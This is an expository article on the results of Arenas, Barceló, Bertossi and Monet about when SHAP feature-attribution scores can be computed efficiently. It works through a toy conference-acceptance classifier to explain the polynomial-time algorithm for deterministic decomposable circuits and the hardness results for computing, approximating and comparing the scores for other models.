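# Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet on when SHAP explanations can be computed efficiently

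## What is a SHAP score, and what did the four authors set out to prove?

A SHAP score measures how much one input feature contributed to a single decision of a machine-learning classifier. The score is positive if the feature's value pushed the classifier towards "yes" and negative if it pushed towards "no". Lundberg and Lee (2017) coined the name, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They built on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

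SHAP scores are popular, but computing them exactly can take far too long. Marcelo Arenas, Pablo Barceló, Leopoldo Bertossi and Mikaël Monet worked out for which classifiers the computation is fast and for which it is almost certainly infeasible. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations for Classification* (2021) gave a fast algorithm for one large family of classifiers. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2023) extended the algorithm and added several proofs of hardness.

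### A decision and its scores

Both papers use a toy classifier that decides which submissions a conference accepts. It looks at four yes-or-no features of a paper: whether it follows the guidelines (fg), has a deep theoretical result (dtr), offers a new framework (nf) and has nice applications (na). It accepts a paper when

fg AND (dtr OR (NOT dtr AND nf AND na))

holds. So a paper must follow the guidelines, and it needs either deep theory or, failing that, both a new framework and nice applications.

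Suppose a classifier accepts a paper with fg = 1, dtr = 0, nf = 1 and na = 1, and we want to know which of those four values mattered and how much. We can more or less see the answer when the rule is this short, but not when the model is learned and has two hundred features, so we use scores to measure how much each value mattered.

An *entity* is an input to the classifier that assigns a value to every feature. The paper just described is an entity, called e below. X is the set of features, n is the number of features, and M(e) is the classifier's output on e, which is 1 if it accepts e and 0 if it rejects e. Four binary features give 2⁴ = 16 entities, and this classifier accepts five of them, namely e and the four that have both fg and dtr.

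To measure what a feature's value contributed, we need to know what the classifier would do on average without that information. Computing this average requires a probability distribution over entities. Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet use *product distributions*, in which the features are independent. Each feature x has a probability p(x) of being 1, and the probability of an entity is the product of p(x) over the features with value 1, times the product of 1 − p(x) over the features with value 0. If 90% of submissions follow the guidelines and each of the other three features is 1 with probability 1/2, e has probability 0.9 × 0.5³ = 0.1125. Setting every p(x) to 1/2 gives the *uniform distribution*, under which all entities are equally likely. The example uses the uniform distribution from here on.

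Independence is a strong assumption, since real features tend to be correlated. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, give two reasons for assuming it anyway. A model trained to predict labels usually comes without a model of the data, so it helps to assume a distribution that is easy to estimate, and independence also makes many averages easy to compute. Lundberg and Lee had already used it as a simplification. Independence also removes an ambiguity about whether to average an unknown feature over the entities that share the known values or over the whole population. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices give the same scores only when the features are independent.

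Now fix a set S of features at the values they have in e, and let the remaining features vary at random. The expected output of the classifier is then

φ(S) = E[ M(e′) | e′ agrees with e on every feature in S ].

When no features are fixed, φ(∅) is the classifier's average output, here 5/16. When all of them are fixed, φ(X) = M(e) = 1. Fixing only fg gives φ({fg}) = 5/8, because the classifier accepts five of the eight papers that follow the guidelines. Fixing only dtr gives φ({dtr}) = 1/8, because it accepts only one of the eight papers without deep theory.

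The *SHAP score* of a feature x is a weighted average of how much φ changes when x joins the fixed features:

SHAP(M, e, x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain x. The weights look odd but have a simple reading. Imagine revealing the features of e one at a time, in random order. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S come before x. The score is therefore the average jump in the classifier's expected output at the moment when x comes to light.

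For dtr in the example, the sum has eight terms:

| Already fixed (S) | φ(S) | φ(S ∪ {dtr}) | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5/16 | 1/8 | −3/16 | 1/4 |
| fg | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| nf | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| na | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/12 |
| fg, nf | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| fg, na | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| nf, na | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| fg, nf, na | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

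Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives −9/64. The classifier accepted the paper, but the lack of deep theory counted against it. Two of the changes are zero because deep theory makes no difference to this classifier once a paper is known to have both a new framework and nice applications.

For the same entity, Arenas and colleagues report scores of 23/64 for fg and 15/64 each for the other two features, nf and na. The scores for nf and na are equal because swapping these features leaves the rule unchanged. Following the guidelines (fg) has the highest score, as one would expect, because it is the only feature that every accepted paper must have.

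A SHAP score depends on the distribution as well as the rule. If every submission followed the guidelines, so that p(fg) = 1, then learning that e follows them would not change any expectation, and fg would score zero even though the rule would still reject any paper that broke the guidelines.

The four scores add up to 44/64, or 11/16, which equals M(e) − φ(∅) = 1 − 5/16. This illustrates the *efficiency property*, which is that for any classifier and any entity, the scores sum to the classifier's output minus its average output. The property holds because revealing the features in any order takes φ from φ(∅) to φ(X), so the jumps add up to φ(X) − φ(∅), and averaging over orders does not change that total. Lundberg and Lee call essentially the same property "local accuracy". They proved that only the Shapley formula satisfies it together with two other conditions. The first is that a missing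 feature gets no credit. The second is that a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are.

### The cost of the formula

The table had eight rows because the three other features have 2³ = 8 subsets. With n features it has 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows and needs 2ⁿ values of φ. Each value is an average over the 2^(n−|S|) entities that agree with e on S. Someone who follows the definition literally therefore evaluates the classifier 3ⁿ times, which is 81 times for the conference example, about 3.5 billion for 20 features, and more than 10²³ for 50. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact computation from the definition at about 20 features.

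Complexity theorists consider a problem feasible if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The direct method takes far more steps than that because it visits every subset, but a better algorithm might compute the same number without doing so.

One can argue that a problem has no efficient method by comparing it with another that people believe to be hard. The comparison here is with *model counting*, the problem of counting the entities a classifier accepts (five, in the example). A problem is *#P-hard*, pronounced "sharp-P hard", if a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for counting the satisfying assignments of any Boolean formula. Hardly anyone believes such a counting method exists, because it would also determine whether a formula has any satisfying assignment,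 which would show that P = NP. Model counting is a natural comparison for SHAP scores because, under the uniform distribution, φ(∅) is the number of accepted entities divided by 2ⁿ.

### Circuits that are deterministic and decomposable

Whether a shortcut exists depends on how the classifier is represented. The four authors chose *Boolean circuits*. A Boolean circuit is a network without loops. Its inputs are features or the constants 0 and 1, its inner nodes are AND, OR and NOT gates, and its single output gate gives the decision. The conference classifier, drawn this way, has four logic gates. The top AND gate takes fg and the output of an OR gate. The OR gate takes dtr and the output of a second AND gate, which takes NOT dtr, nf and na.

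Every Boolean classifier has a circuit, so the form alone guarantees nothing. Two restrictions make the difference.

A circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs of each AND gate share no features. In the example, one input of the top AND gate depends on fg, and the other depends on dtr, nf and na. The lower AND gate has three inputs, one depending on each of dtr, nf and na. Neither gate has inputs that share a feature, so the circuit is decomposable.

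A circuit is *deterministic* if no entity makes two inputs of the same OR gate true. This circuit has only one OR gate. Its left input is true only when dtr = 1 and its right input only when dtr = 0, so they are never both true. Neither condition concerns NOT gates.

Determinism and decomposability are properties of the circuit, and a different circuit for the same classifier may lack them. Dropping "NOT dtr" from the rule gives fg AND (dtr OR (nf AND na)), which accepts the same five papers. But this shorter circuit is not deterministic, because a paper with all four features makes both inputs of the OR gate true. Rewriting the rule as fg AND (dtr OR nf) AND (dtr OR na) loses decomposability too, because dtr then appears in two inputs of an AND gate.

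A circuit with both properties is a *tractable circuit*. Probabilities add at its OR gates and, under a product distribution, multiply at its AND gates. The probability that a random paper is accepted is therefore 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 5/16, which can be calculated without listing the entities. The polynomial-time algorithm for SHAP scores builds on this observation.

Tractable circuits may sound exotic, but they include some familiar models, above all decision trees. A binary decision tree asks about one feature at a time and ends in a leaf marked 0 or 1. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, the preprint of the conference paper, spell out the standard translation. Working up from the leaves, turn each leaf into a constant, and turn each node that asks about x into

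(NOT x AND circuit of the 0-branch) OR (x AND circuit of the 1-branch).

The OR gate is deterministic because x cannot be both 0 and 1. The AND gates are decomposable because no path tests x twice, so x does not occur further down the tree. The translation takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

For example, a tree for the conference classifier tests fg first and rejects if the answer is no. It then tests dtr and accepts if the answer is yes. Otherwise it tests nf and then na, and rejects at the first no. The translation turns the na node into (NOT na AND 0) OR (na AND 1), which simplifies to na. The nf node becomes nf AND na, the dtr node becomes (NOT dtr AND nf AND na) OR dtr, and the root puts "fg AND" in front. The result is the circuit from the two papers, except for the order of the OR gate's inputs.

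The same translation works for *free binary decision diagrams* (FBDDs), which are decision trees whose branches can merge, as long as no path tests a feature twice. *Ordered* diagrams (OBDDs) are the special case in which every path tests the features in the same order. Circuits in *deterministic decomposable negation normal form* (d-DNNF) are another special case of tractable circuits, in which NOT gates apply only directly to features. These formats all come from *knowledge compilation*, which studies how to translate a model into an equivalent form on which certain questions are easy to answer. A result about tractable circuits covers all these formats. It is also stronger than a result about decision trees, because a tractable circuit can be exponentially smaller than any decision tree, or even any FBDD, for the same classifier.

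### The question and the two papers

In 2020, Scott Lundberg and several co-authors described a polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores on decision trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues, working at the same time as Arenas and colleagues, showed with a concrete example that this algorithm is incorrect as stated. Arenas and colleagues made the milder criticism that the published proof had too few details to follow. They asked more generally which kinds of classifier allow SHAP scores to be computed efficiently.

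The conference paper, published in the AAAI proceedings in May 2021, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores on tractable circuits. It first treats the uniform distribution, where the proof reduces to counting entities, and then general product distributions, where entities have unequal weights and the counting argument no longer works. The paper also proves that both restrictions on the circuit are necessary, because removing either one makes exact computation #P-hard.

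In the 58-page journal version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Arenas and colleagues ask whether one can still approximate SHAP scores, or tell which of two features scores higher, when exact scores cannot be computed efficiently. They prove that, under standard assumptions, even these easier tasks have no efficient general method for some very simple classifiers. They also extend the algorithm to features with any finite number of values, such as a colour or an age bracket. The conference paper had listed that extension as future work, along with distributions that capture correlations between features. The algorithm in the journal version still requires a product distribution, so it does not handle such correlations.

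## How are SHAP scores computed in polynomial time on tractable circuits?

The main positive result of Arenas and colleagues is Theorem 2 of their 2023 paper. Given a tractable circuit C, a rational probability p(y) for each feature y, an entity e and a feature x, one can compute SHAP(C, e, x) in time polynomial in the size of these inputs.

The proof first rewrites the score, which is defined using 2ⁿ separate expectations, in terms of 2n sums. It then computes those sums by working through the circuit from its inputs to its output.

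### Grouping the sets by size

The weight of a set S in the SHAP formula depends only on how many features S contains, so the score can be computed from the total change over all sets of each size. In the earlier table for dtr, the changes total −3/16 for the empty set, −5/8 for the three single features, −1/2 for the three pairs and 0 for the full triple. Weighting these totals by 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 and adding them gives −9/64, as before.

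The next step removes x from the circuit. Let C₁ and C₀ be the circuits obtained by replacing x with the constants 1 and 0, respectively. Both are still tractable, since fixing a feature cannot make the inputs of an AND gate share features or make two inputs of an OR gate true together. Let φ₁(S) and φ₀(S) be the expected outputs of C₁ and C₀ when the features in S have their values from e.

If x is unknown, it equals 1 with probability p(x). Because the features are independent, this probability is the same whatever S contains, so

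φ(S) = p(x) · φ₁(S) + (1 − p(x)) · φ₀(S).

If x is known, φ(S ∪ {x}) is φ₁(S) when e(x) = 1 and φ₀(S) when e(x) = 0, where e(x) is the value of x in e. Subtracting gives the same expression in both cases:

φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S) = (e(x) − p(x)) · (φ₁(S) − φ₀(S)).

Now let H₁(k) be the sum of φ₁(S) over all sets S of k features other than x, and define H₀(k) in the same way from φ₀. The score becomes

SHAP(C, e, x) = (e(x) − p(x)) · Σ [ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! ] · [ H₁(k) − H₀(k) ],

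where k runs from 0 to n − 1. That leaves only 2n numbers to find. But each of them is still a sum over a possibly exponential number of sets, and for an arbitrary classifier there may be no quick way to get it.

### Computing the sums gate by gate

Suppose the value of a gate g in C₁ or C₀ depends on m features. For each k from 0 to m, let α(k) be the sum of the probabilities that g is true given the values in e of the features in S, where S ranges over all sets of k of these m features. At the output gate, these numbers are the sums H₁(k) or H₀(k) used in the formula.

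It is convenient to write the array α(0), …, α(m) as a polynomial,

A(z) = α(0) + α(1)z + … + α(m)zᵐ.

For now, the variable z serves only to count the fixed features. Once larger AND and OR gates are split into chains of two-input gates, five rules give the polynomial of every gate. In these rules, A₁ and A₂ are the polynomials of a gate's inputs.

| Gate | Its polynomial | What the rule relies on |
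|---|---|---|
| constant a | a | nothing |
| feature y | p(y) + e(y)z | independence |
| NOT | (1 + z)ᵐ − A₁(z) | nothing further |
| OR | A₁(z) + A₂(z) | determinism, and inputs with the same features |
| AND | A₁(z) · A₂(z) | decomposability and independence |

A feature y is true with probability p(y) while unknown and has the value e(y) once fixed, which gives the two coefficients in the second row. For a NOT gate, each set S contributes one minus the probability that the input is true. The number of sets of size k is "m choose k", which is the coefficient of zᵏ in (1 + z)ᵐ.

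At an OR gate, determinism means that at most one input is true, so the gate's probability is the sum of its inputs' probabilities. Without determinism, the sum would count some entities twice. For example, the shorter version of the example circuit contains dtr OR (nf AND na), which is true with probability 5/8 under the uniform distribution, but adding the probabilities of its two inputs gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

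At an AND gate, any set S of k features splits in exactly one way into i features of the first input and k − i features of the second, because decomposable inputs share no features. Since the features are independent, the probability that both inputs are true given S is the product of their separate probabilities. Summing over all the splits gives

α(k) = α₁(0)α₂(k) + α₁(1)α₂(k − 1) + … + α₁(k)α₂(0),

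with α₁ or α₂ read as zero beyond the end of its array. This operation is called a *convolution*, and it is how one multiplies two polynomials. It fails when the inputs share a feature. In (dtr OR nf) AND (dtr OR na), each input is true with probability 3/4, but the product 9/16 is less than the true probability of 5/8.

The OR rule has one more condition, that both inputs depend on the same features. Otherwise the two polynomials sum over different collections of sets. In the example circuit, the left input of the OR gate depends only on dtr, while the right input depends on dtr, nf and na. *Smoothing* repairs the mismatch by attaching (y OR NOT y) to an input, through an AND gate, for each feature y that the input lacks. The added expression is always true, so the circuit makes the same decisions, and it remains deterministic and decomposable. By the rules above, the polynomial of (y OR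 NOT y) is

p(y) + e(y)z + (1 + z) − p(y) − e(y)z = 1 + z.

Smoothing therefore multiplies an input's polynomial by 1 + z for each missing feature.

For the uniform distribution, Arenas and colleagues gave a version in 2021 that uses only whole numbers. For each ℓ, it counts the accepted entities that agree with e on exactly ℓ features. An entity with ℓ agreements contributes to φ(S) for "ℓ choose k" sets S of size k, so the counts determine the sum of φ(S) over all sets of each size. For the paper with fg = 1, dtr = 0, nf = 1 and na = 1, the numbers of accepted papers with one, two, three and four agreements are 1, 2, 1 and 1. The sum of φ(S) over the four single features is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/8 = 12/8, which matches 5/8 + 1/8 + 3/8 + 3/8. Counts are not enough for other product distributions, so the general algorithm carries sums of probabilities up the circuit.

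### The four scores of the example

Take the same paper and the uniform distribution, and let x be nf. Setting nf to 1 turns the circuit into

C₁ = fg AND (dtr OR (NOT dtr AND na)).

Setting nf to 0 makes the right input of the OR gate false, which leaves C₀ = fg AND dtr.

The features fg and na both have the polynomial 1/2 + z. The polynomial of dtr is 1/2, because dtr is 0 for the paper being classified. The polynomial of NOT dtr is therefore (1 + z) − 1/2 = 1/2 + z.

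In C₁, the lower AND gate has the polynomial (1/2 + z)² = 1/4 + z + z². The left input of the OR gate, dtr, lacks the feature na, so smoothing turns its 1/2 into 1/2 + z/2. Adding the two gives 3/4 + (3/2)z + z² for the OR gate. Multiplying by 1/2 + z for fg gives the output:

3/8 + (3/2)z + 2z² + z³.

In C₀, the lower AND gate contributes nothing. The output is (1/2 + z)(1/2 + z/2), or

1/4 + (3/4)z + (1/2)z².

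The difference between the two outputs is 1/8 + (3/4)z + (3/2)z² + z³, which equals (1/2 + z)³. A new framework changes the decision only for papers that follow the guidelines, lack deep theory and have nice applications, so the difference is the polynomial of fg AND NOT dtr AND na.

It remains to weight the coefficients and multiply by e(nf) − p(nf) = 1/2:

1/2 × (1/4 × 1/8 + 1/12 × 3/4 + 1/12 × 3/2 + 1/4 × 1) = 15/64.

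The same procedure gives the other scores.

| Feature x | H₁(k) − H₀(k) for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 | e(x) − p(x) | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fg | 5/8, 7/4, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 23/64 |
| dtr | 3/8, 5/4, 1, 0 | −1/2 | −9/64 |
| nf | 1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2 | 15/64 |
| na | 1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2 | 15/64 |

None of the differences is negative, because no feature counts against a paper under this rule. The score of dtr is negative only because this paper has dtr = 0. The four scores again sum to 44/64, as the efficiency property requires.

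### Running time, and features with more than two values

Algorithm 1 in the 2023 paper smooths the circuit and then applies the rules. Smoothing is the wasteful step, since it takes O(|C| · |X|) time, where |C| is the number of wires in the circuit and |X| is the number of features (Karmakar, Monet and colleagues, 2024, *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions*). The smoothed circuit can therefore be larger than the original by a factor of about |X|, and each of its AND gates may need up to about |X|² multiplications.

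Algorithm 2 avoids the extra gates by using binomial coefficients to account directly for the features missing from an OR gate's input, which amounts to multiplying by the right power of 1 + z. Arenas and colleagues give its running time for one feature as O(|C| · |X|²), if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. For a circuit with 1,000 wires and 50 features, that is a few million steps, up to a constant factor, while applying the definition literally would take more than 10²³ evaluations.

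Arithmetic adds to the running time because the fractions get longer as the computation moves up the circuit. Karmakar and colleagues found that in their own algorithm, which solves a related problem about uncertain databases, numerators and denominators grow to roughly b · |X| bits when the given probabilities have at most b bits. They multiply the running time by that amount, and it remains polynomial.

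Theorem 5 of the 2023 paper extends the result to features with any finite number of values. The circuit's inputs are then tests like "colour = red". While y is unknown, a test "y = v" is true with the probability of v. Once y is fixed, the test is true if v is the entity's value and false otherwise. Its polynomial is therefore the probability of v, plus z if e(y) = v. The rules for NOT, OR and AND stay the same, and a missing feature still contributes 1 + z, because its probabilities sum to one and exactly one of its values is the entity's. For the feature x being scored, one circuit for each possible value of x replaces the two circuits C₁ and C₀, and φ(S) is the average of the new circuits' expected outputs.

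### A theorem that covers any model

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved a more general theorem. It covers any function whose output on a given entity is easy to compute and whose features are independent and take finitely many values, Boolean or not. For such a function, computing SHAP scores is equivalent, up to polynomial time, to computing the function's expected value under product distributions, so an efficient method for either problem yields one for the other.

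One direction follows from the efficiency property, because the expected value of F equals F(e) minus the sum of the scores. The other direction is harder to prove, and its proof gives the variable z a meaning.

Let G be the function F with x set to 1 or to 0, so that G has n − 1 features, and let H(k) be the sum of its conditional expectations over all sets of size k. Choose a number z > 0 and draw a random entity as follows. For each feature y separately, copy the value from e with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw a value from the original distribution. For a binary feature, the probability of drawing 1 shifts from p(y) to

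(p(y) + e(y)z) / (1 + z).

The copied features form a particular set S with probability z^|S| / (1 + z)ⁿ⁻¹, and given S the expected output of G is its conditional expectation φ(S). Averaging over all S and multiplying through gives

H(0) + H(1)z + … + H(n − 1)zⁿ⁻¹ = (1 + z)ⁿ⁻¹ · E_z[G],

where E_z[G] is the expected output of G under the shifted probabilities. Van den Broeck and colleagues derive this identity algebraically.

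In the example, let G be the circuit with nf set to 1, and let z = 1. The probabilities of fg and na rise from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability of dtr falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The circuit then accepts with probability 3/4 × (1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4) = 39/64. Multiplying by 2³ gives 39/8, which equals the sum of the coefficients 3/8, 3/2, 2 and 1 found above.

So we can evaluate this polynomial at any point by computing expected values. It has n unknown coefficients, and n different values of z give n linear equations for them. Each equation has the coefficients 1, z, z², …, zⁿ⁻¹, so together they form a *Vandermonde system*, which has exactly one solution because the values of z are distinct. Solving the system once with x set to 1 and once with x set to 0 yields all the sums in the SHAP formula. Setting x to 1 or 0 only requires changing its probability to 1 or 0, so the method doesn't depend on the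 model's internal structure.

Van den Broeck and colleagues first reduce each feature with more than two values to a binary one that records whether the feature has the entity's value. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, give a shorter proof that needs no such reduction and uses 2n expected values for each score. They also show that the method works for any score whose weights depend only on the size of S. One of these is the *Banzhaf value*, which gives every set the same weight. Computing it requires only the sum of the polynomial's coefficients, which is the polynomial's value at z = 1, so two expected values are enough for each feature.

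Computing expected values on a tractable circuit takes linear time, so the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues implies Theorem 2. Arenas and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2021 paper and noted that the methods differ. Both methods find the same polynomial. Van den Broeck and colleagues evaluate it at n points and then recover the coefficients, while the direct algorithm computes the coefficients as it moves up the circuit.

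The direct algorithm is simpler than the general method because it needs neither repeated evaluations under artificial probabilities nor a system of equations, but it is not faster on the published bounds. The general method computes a linear number of expected values and solves the equations in O(n³) steps, so it takes O(n|C| + n³) steps for one feature of a tractable circuit. That is no worse than the direct algorithm's O(|C|n²) when the circuit has at least as many wires as features. The direct algorithm also avoids Vandermonde systems, which are notoriously sensitive to rounding errors when solved with floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions. Karmakar and colleagues, who include Monet, had already proved polynomial time for their database problem by a chain of reductions, but they also wrote a direct circuit algorithm because it was "easier and more natural to implement", and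 used it in their experiments.

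## Why are SHAP scores hard to compute, approximate or compare for other models?

Outside the tractable circuits, computing SHAP scores is at least as hard as model counting. Lemma 7 of the 2023 paper gives the link. Write #SAT(M) for the number of entities that a classifier M accepts. Under the uniform distribution, every entity e satisfies

#SAT(M) = 2ⁿ · (M(e) − the sum of the n SHAP scores of e).

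This follows from the efficiency property, because the scores sum to M(e) − φ(∅) and φ(∅) is #SAT(M)/2ⁿ. In the conference example, M(e) is 1 and the scores sum to 44/64, so the number of accepted papers is 2⁴ × (1 − 44/64) = 5.

So anyone who can compute SHAP scores quickly can also count quickly. They pick any entity, such as the one with all zeros, run the classifier on it once, compute its n scores and apply the formula. The argument works for every class of classifiers whose output on a single entity is easy to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses it to prove #P-hardness for neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate neural networks, one per feature.

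### Dropping determinism or decomposability

Theorem 6 applies the lemma to circuits that have only one of the two properties. Counting the entities that an arbitrary Boolean circuit accepts is #P-hard, so it is enough to rewrite an arbitrary circuit as one that is decomposable, or as one that is deterministic. De Morgan's laws do both. They let us replace a AND b by NOT (NOT a OR NOT b), so that fg AND (dtr OR (nf AND na)), for example, becomes

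NOT (NOT fg OR NOT (dtr OR NOT (NOT nf OR NOT na))).

This circuit is trivially decomposable because it has no AND gates. The opposite replacement removes every OR gate, which makes the circuit trivially deterministic. Both replacements take linear time and leave the classifier unchanged. A fast method for computing SHAP scores on either kind of circuit would therefore give a fast way to count the inputs that any circuit accepts.

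The hardness does not depend on this use of NOT gates. A *DNF formula* is an OR of terms, each an AND of features or negated features, such as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND c). It is already decomposable and its NOT gates apply only to features, yet counting the entities it accepts is #P-hard. Counting is also #P-hard for formulas that are ANDs of clauses, such as (a OR b) AND (b OR c), and we can make these formulas deterministic by rewriting each clause a OR b as a OR (NOT a AND b).

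When Arenas and colleagues call both properties necessary, they mean that the larger class is hard as a whole. Particular circuits outside the tractable class, and even whole families of them, can still be easy. The shorter circuit for the conference classifier is not deterministic, but it has the same scores as the longer one because it accepts the same papers. DNF formulas with ten terms need not be deterministic either, but inclusion–exclusion gives the expected value of each from at most 1,023 products, and by the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues, their SHAP scores can then be computed in polynomial time.

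### Approximating with a small relative error

Many quantities that are hard to compute exactly are easy to approximate, such as the number of entities a DNF formula accepts. An algorithm approximates a quantity v with *relative error* ε if it runs in polynomial time and, with probability at least 3/4, returns a number that differs from v by at most ε|v|. For a score of 15/64 and ε = 0.1, that number must lie between about 0.211 and 0.258. A *fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme* (FPRAS) does this for any ε > 0, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε.

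In 1989, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras gave a fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) for counting the entities that satisfy a DNF formula. Their algorithm picks a term with probability proportional to the number of entities that satisfy it, then picks one of those entities uniformly at random. It records a hit if the entity satisfies no earlier term in the formula. Each entity that satisfies the formula can score a hit through exactly one term, so the probability of a hit times the sum of the terms' counts equals the number of such entities. With k terms, this probability is at least 1/k, so a modest number of draws is enough to estimate it accurately.

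SHAP scores for DNF formulas behave differently. The proof involves two classes of yes-or-no problems with fast randomized algorithms. A problem is in *RP* if a randomized polynomial-time algorithm accepts every yes-instance with probability at least 3/4 and never accepts a no-instance. It is in *BPP* if such an algorithm errs with probability at most 1/4 on every instance, whether the right answer is yes or no. Complexity theorists widely believe that RP is smaller than NP, but the two would be equal if BPP contained all of NP.

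Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates SHAP scores for DNF formulas within any fixed relative error below 100% (Proposition 8). Let D be a DNF formula and x a feature that does not occur in it. Consider the classifier D OR x under the uniform distribution, and an entity with x = 1. The classifier always accepts once x is known, so adding x to a set S changes φ by 1 − φ(S), which is never negative. The score is therefore zero if D is true for every entity, and positive otherwise, because then φ(∅) < 1.

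The score is therefore zero exactly when D is always true. Apart from its 1/4 chance of failure, an algorithm with a relative error below 100% must return zero when the score is zero and a nonzero value otherwise, so it would decide whether D is always true. This is as hard as satisfiability, because D is always true exactly when NOT D has no satisfying assignment.

The counting scheme doesn't help because the score of x depends on the entities that D *rejects*. If D accepts all but one of 2⁵⁰ entities, we can't detect the rejected one from an estimate of the accepted number that is only accurate to within 1%.

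### Formulas without negation

The question behind Proposition 8, whether a formula is always true, is trivial for *monotone* formulas, which have no negated features. The all-zero entity makes every term false, so the answer is always no. But Theorem 9 shows that approximation is still hard for monotone DNF formulas with at most two features per term, again unless NP = RP.

The proof turns a graph G with n nodes into a formula D. The features of D are the nodes of G, and D has a term "a AND b" for every two nodes a and b with no edge between them. An entity selects the nodes to which it gives value 1. D rejects the entity exactly when the selected nodes form a *clique*, meaning that every two of them share an edge.

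If the model is again D OR x and every feature of the entity is 1, the change when x joins S is half the probability that D rejects given S. The score of x is therefore half the probability that a random set of nodes is a clique, if we draw the set by choosing k uniformly from 0 to n, including k random nodes, and then including each other node with probability 1/2. Arenas and colleagues write this quantity, which we call c(G), as a weighted count of cliques.

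Suppose G has three nodes a, b and c and one edge, between a and b. Then D is (a AND c) OR (b AND c), and the cliques are the empty set, the three single nodes and {a, b}. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the random set is a clique with probability 5/8, 5/12, 1/6 and 0, respectively. The average is 29/96, so c(G) = 29/192.

In the problem *GapClique*, we know that a graph G either has a clique of m nodes or has no clique larger than m/3, and we must decide which. This is NP-hard by the PCP theorem, which is about proofs that one can verify by checking a few random places. An approximation of c(G) doesn't immediately solve GapClique, because many small cliques can contribute more to c(G) than one large one.

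To make the large cliques dominate, the proof replaces each node by n² copies. It connects all copies of the same node, and connects copies of different nodes whenever the original nodes share an edge. A clique of s nodes now gives rise to (2^(n²) − 1)^s cliques, one for each way of choosing a nonempty set of copies of every node in it. The score for the enlarged graph obeys these bounds:

| Original graph | Score for the enlarged graph |
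|---|---|
| has a clique of m nodes | at least 2^(mn²) / [(n³ + 1) · 2^(n³+1)] |
| has no clique larger than m/3 | at most 2^(2mn²/3 + n) / 2^(n³+1) |

The second exponent contains 2m/3 rather than m/3 because larger cliques are more numerous and more heavily weighted. The proof therefore starts from a gap of three, as a gap of two would not separate these bounds. For large n, the first bound exceeds the second by more than any constant factor, so an approximation with any fixed relative error below 100% would decide GapClique.

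Approximation is equally hard for DNF formulas whose features are all negated, and for ANDs of two-feature clauses in which either all features are negated or none are. This is because swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves the scores unchanged, and negating the classifier only flips their signs.

### Comparing two features

Users often only want to know which feature mattered more, but ranking features is not, in general, easier than computing their scores. Theorem 16 shows that if a BPP algorithm could decide whether one feature scores higher than another for monotone DNF formulas with at most three features per term, then NP would equal RP.

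The proof first builds a formula in which comparing two features amounts to comparing two graphs. Let G and H be graphs on the same nodes, with formulas D and E as above, and consider

(D AND y) OR (E AND x)

on the entity with x = y = 0 and every other feature equal to 1. Attaching x or y to each two-feature term gives the three features per term. Once we know that x = 0, only the part with D can accept, and once we know that y = 0, only the part with E can. The score of y minus the score of x works out to c(G) − c(H), so comparing x and y reveals which graph has the larger clique score.

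Next, the proof measures G against reference graphs, each consisting of t isolated nodes and a clique of the other n − t. The clique score of such a graph is

1/[(t + 1) · 2^(t+1)] + t(n + 2)/[n(n + 1) · 2^(n+1)].

For the three-node graph above, n = 3 and t = 1, so the formula gives 1/8 + 5/192 = 29/192. Arenas and colleagues print the second term as t/[n(n + 1) · 2ⁿ], which would make the total 26/192, because they don't count the isolated nodes as one-node cliques when S is empty. The proof works with either formula.

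All graphs in the proof have at least two isolated nodes, so the reference graph with t = 2 scores at least as high as G. We then increase t until G scores higher than the reference graph, and return the midpoint between the last two reference scores. If G never scores higher, its score equals that of the last reference graph. This takes at most n − 1 comparisons and estimates c(G) with a relative error of at most 90%. Theorem 9 rules out even an estimate this rough.

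### What sampling can still do

These proofs concern relative error and exact comparisons. A simple method works for any classifier we can run if a fixed *additive error* is acceptable, meaning the estimate may be off by up to, say, 0.01 whatever the score.

A sampling algorithm draws a random order of the features and lets S be the features that come before x. It draws a random entity from the product distribution and overwrites its features in S with their values from e. It runs the classifier, overwrites x with its value from e, and runs the classifier again. The second output minus the first is −1, 0 or 1. The expected value of this difference is the SHAP score, because the probability of drawing each S equals its weight in the SHAP formula and, for a given S, the first output averages to φ(S) and the second to φ(S ∪ {x}).

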